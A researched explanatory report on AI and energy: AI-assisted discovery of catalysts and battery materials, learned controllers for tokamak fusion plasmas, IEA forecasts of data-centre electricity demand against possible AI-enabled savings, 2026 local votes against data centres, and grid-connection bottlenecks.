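Results are more convincing when researchers measure how well a material works. In 2025 a group at MIT described CRESt, a system that combines AI models with laboratory robots. It tried more than 900 mixtures over three months and found an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The improvement is real, but few people use this type of fuel cell. Spencer and Singh describe a battery project at a US laboratory where AI predicted materials' properties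 1,500 times as fast as the usual calculations. One candidate material could reduce the lithium a battery needs by about 70%, but it still has to be developed into a product.

That step can take a long time. Lithium-ion batteries took about two decades to go from early research in the 1970s to Sony's first commercial product in 1991. If a battery must survive 3,000 cycles of charge and discharge, and each cycle takes four hours, one full test lasts 500 days. AI can shorten some of this waiting. In 2019, Severson and colleagues used data from a battery's first 100 cycles to predict how many it would last, with an average error of about 9%. Such a model could fail on a battery with a new chemistry, so researchers would still have to run some full tests.

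### Controlling a fusion plasma

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. In a tokamak, the most studied kind of fusion reactor, the fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees, and magnets hold this electrically charged gas, or plasma, away from the walls. A vertically stretched plasma performs better but is unstable. If it drifts upwards, the magnetic forces push it further up. A drift of one millimetre that doubled every millisecond would reach a metre in ten milliseconds, so the control system must correct the plasma's position thousands of times a second.

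In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported the first learned controller to run all of a tokamak's shaping magnets. A neural network was trained in a simulator, then adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second in the real machine. It produced several plasma shapes and also sustained two separate plasmas at once. Engineers could already control plasmas, but they had to design a set of controllers for each new shape. With the network, they only had to describe the goal and train it further.

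Later work dealt with other ways of losing control of the plasma. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to avoid tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects so that heat leaks out. The system could predict them up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the plasma to prevent them. In 2025, in Lausanne, MIT researchers tested a model that plans how to shut a plasma down without damaging the machine. DeepMind is also working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a tokamak under construction in Massachusetts.

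All these tests lasted seconds and used plasmas that produced almost no fusion power. In a working reactor, fusion would supply most of the heat, and nobody has much data on how such a plasma behaves. In 1997, the JET machine in Britain set the tokamak record for the ratio of fusion power to heating power, at about 0.67. A power plant would need a ratio well above 10.

Several problems would remain even with perfect control. High-energy neutrons damage the reactor's walls, and exhaust heat can destroy the parts that carry it away. Tritium is scarce because half of it decays every 12 years. A reactor with 1 GW of fusion power would burn about 56 kg in a year of continuous operation, more than the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own from lithium surrounding the plasma. A much more capable AI could design better walls and magnets, but engineers would have to expose the materials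 to years' worth of neutrons before relying on them.

Fusion would also take a long time to supply much electricity after the first plant worked. A plant that delivers 1 GW of electricity 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Covering just the expected growth in data centres' electricity use between 2025 and 2030 would take about 60 such plants.

### The electricity AI uses

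IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. In April 2026 the IEA expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030. In November it raised this forecast to about 1,000 TWh, with AI-optimised data centres responsible for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

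Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026) gives the IEA's figures for world electricity demand as 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres would therefore grow from 1.7% of the total to 3% and account for about a tenth of the growth. Electric vehicles, air conditioning and industry contribute more to the growth globally.

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but electricity use is still rising because people are giving AI much larger tasks. Spencer and Singh estimate that the chips use about 0.05 watt-hours for a simple text answer from a medium-sized model and about 50 watt-hours for an agent that reasons through several steps. Even if the energy needed for each kind of task fell tenfold, a user who moved from the first to the second would use 100 times as much electricity per task.

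The demand is also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that by November the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

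Much of the new electricity will come from fossil fuels. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports the IEA's forecast that by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of US data centres' electricity and coal will supply about half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Emissions linked to data centres would rise by 70%.

### Savings and demand in the same units

Spencer and Singh estimate that wide adoption of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could save 13.5 exajoules (about 3,750 TWh) a year by 2035. Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025) quotes the IEA's central projection that data centres will use about 1,200 TWh in 2035.

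| Energy per year | EJ | TWh |
|---|---|---|
| World's total energy use today | 450 | 125,000 |
| Data centres in 2025 | 1.7 | 485 |
| Data centres in 2030 | 3.4–3.6 | 950–1,000 |
| Data centres in 2035 | 4.3 | 1,200 |
| Possible savings from existing AI tools in 2035 | 13.5 | 3,750 |
| Extra energy use from AI-driven economic growth in 2035 | 4.5–18 | 1,250–5,000 |

The possible energy savings are about three times what data centres use, so companies would need to achieve 32% of them to offset that use. This figure is slightly too low, because a gas plant burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity. If all the data centres ran on gas, companies would need to achieve 64%.

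AI's effect on economic growth makes the outcome less certain. The IEA estimates that this extra growth could raise world energy use by 1–4% in 2035, and the last row of the table applies that range to today's total. If the increase exceeded about 2%, AI would raise energy use overall even if everyone adopted the energy-saving tools. But people would be richer, and with enough clean power the extra energy use need not cause many emissions.

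The savings might not reduce the load on the grids that serve data centres. A more efficient truck in Brazil saves diesel but doesn't free any electricity in Virginia. The savings also don't depend on most of the new data centres, because many energy tools use older kinds of machine learning or small specialised models, which need far less computing than the leading LLMs. Companies could therefore achieve most of the 13.5 EJ in savings without AGI, and the estimate leaves out anything a more capable AI might invent.

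### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states favoured new limits or requirements on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development and that many told canvassers they were unhappy about utility bills.

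Many of the measures only pause approvals, for a period such as 180 days, or apply only above a certain size, often 25 MW. But the New Carlisle site is about 40 times that size, so a 25 MW cap in practice bans the largest AI data centres.

Local bans have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, while companies expected to open 38 GW by 2027. These figures may understate the opposition, because developers can also abandon a project before anyone bans it. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in a single quarter of 2025. At their figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for a leading AI data centre, those projects would total roughly 2 to 2.5 GW.

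Voters' fear of higher bills is reasonable in some places. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, or $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that used another 1 TWh a year without any new equipment would lower the average cost to $91. If it needed new lines costing $200 million a year and all customers shared that cost, the average would rise to $109. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) says the IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between data-centre growth and electricity prices. An average across many regions can hide both cases, and the effect on local bills depends heavily on who pays for the new lines.

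### What a more capable AI could change

The world already has cheap ways to generate electricity, but it can't connect them to the grid fast enough. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for grid connections, and that annual spending on grids needs to rise by about 50% from $400 billion. Spencer and Singh put the wait at five to ten years for a grid connection in many places, about five years for a gas turbine, and two to three years for a transformer. Another cheap power source, including fusion, would also have to wait for a grid connection.

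AI could do the engineering studies for a new power line, draft the applications and help officials read them. If that work took two years of a ten-year project and AI did it instantly, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of only 1.25 times. Opponents could also use AI to write more objections. The other eight years would be spent negotiating with landowners, holding hearings, making equipment and putting up towers. Capable robots could shorten manufacturing and construction, but someone would have to build the robots first.

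It might be better to avoid needing the line. AI could find places where stronger wires on existing towers would carry more power, or where a battery would do the same job. Data centres could also use less electricity when demand on the grid is highest. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, or about 22 hours at full power. Companies could agree to such cuts with today's technology.

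Companies could also build some AI data centres further from cities, since training a model doesn't require nearby users. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the US are less than 65 km from a city of 100,000 people or more. Remote places often lack strong power lines, however. AI could compare thousands of locations and work out how much compensation a company could afford to offer each town, but residents would still have to decide whether to accept it.
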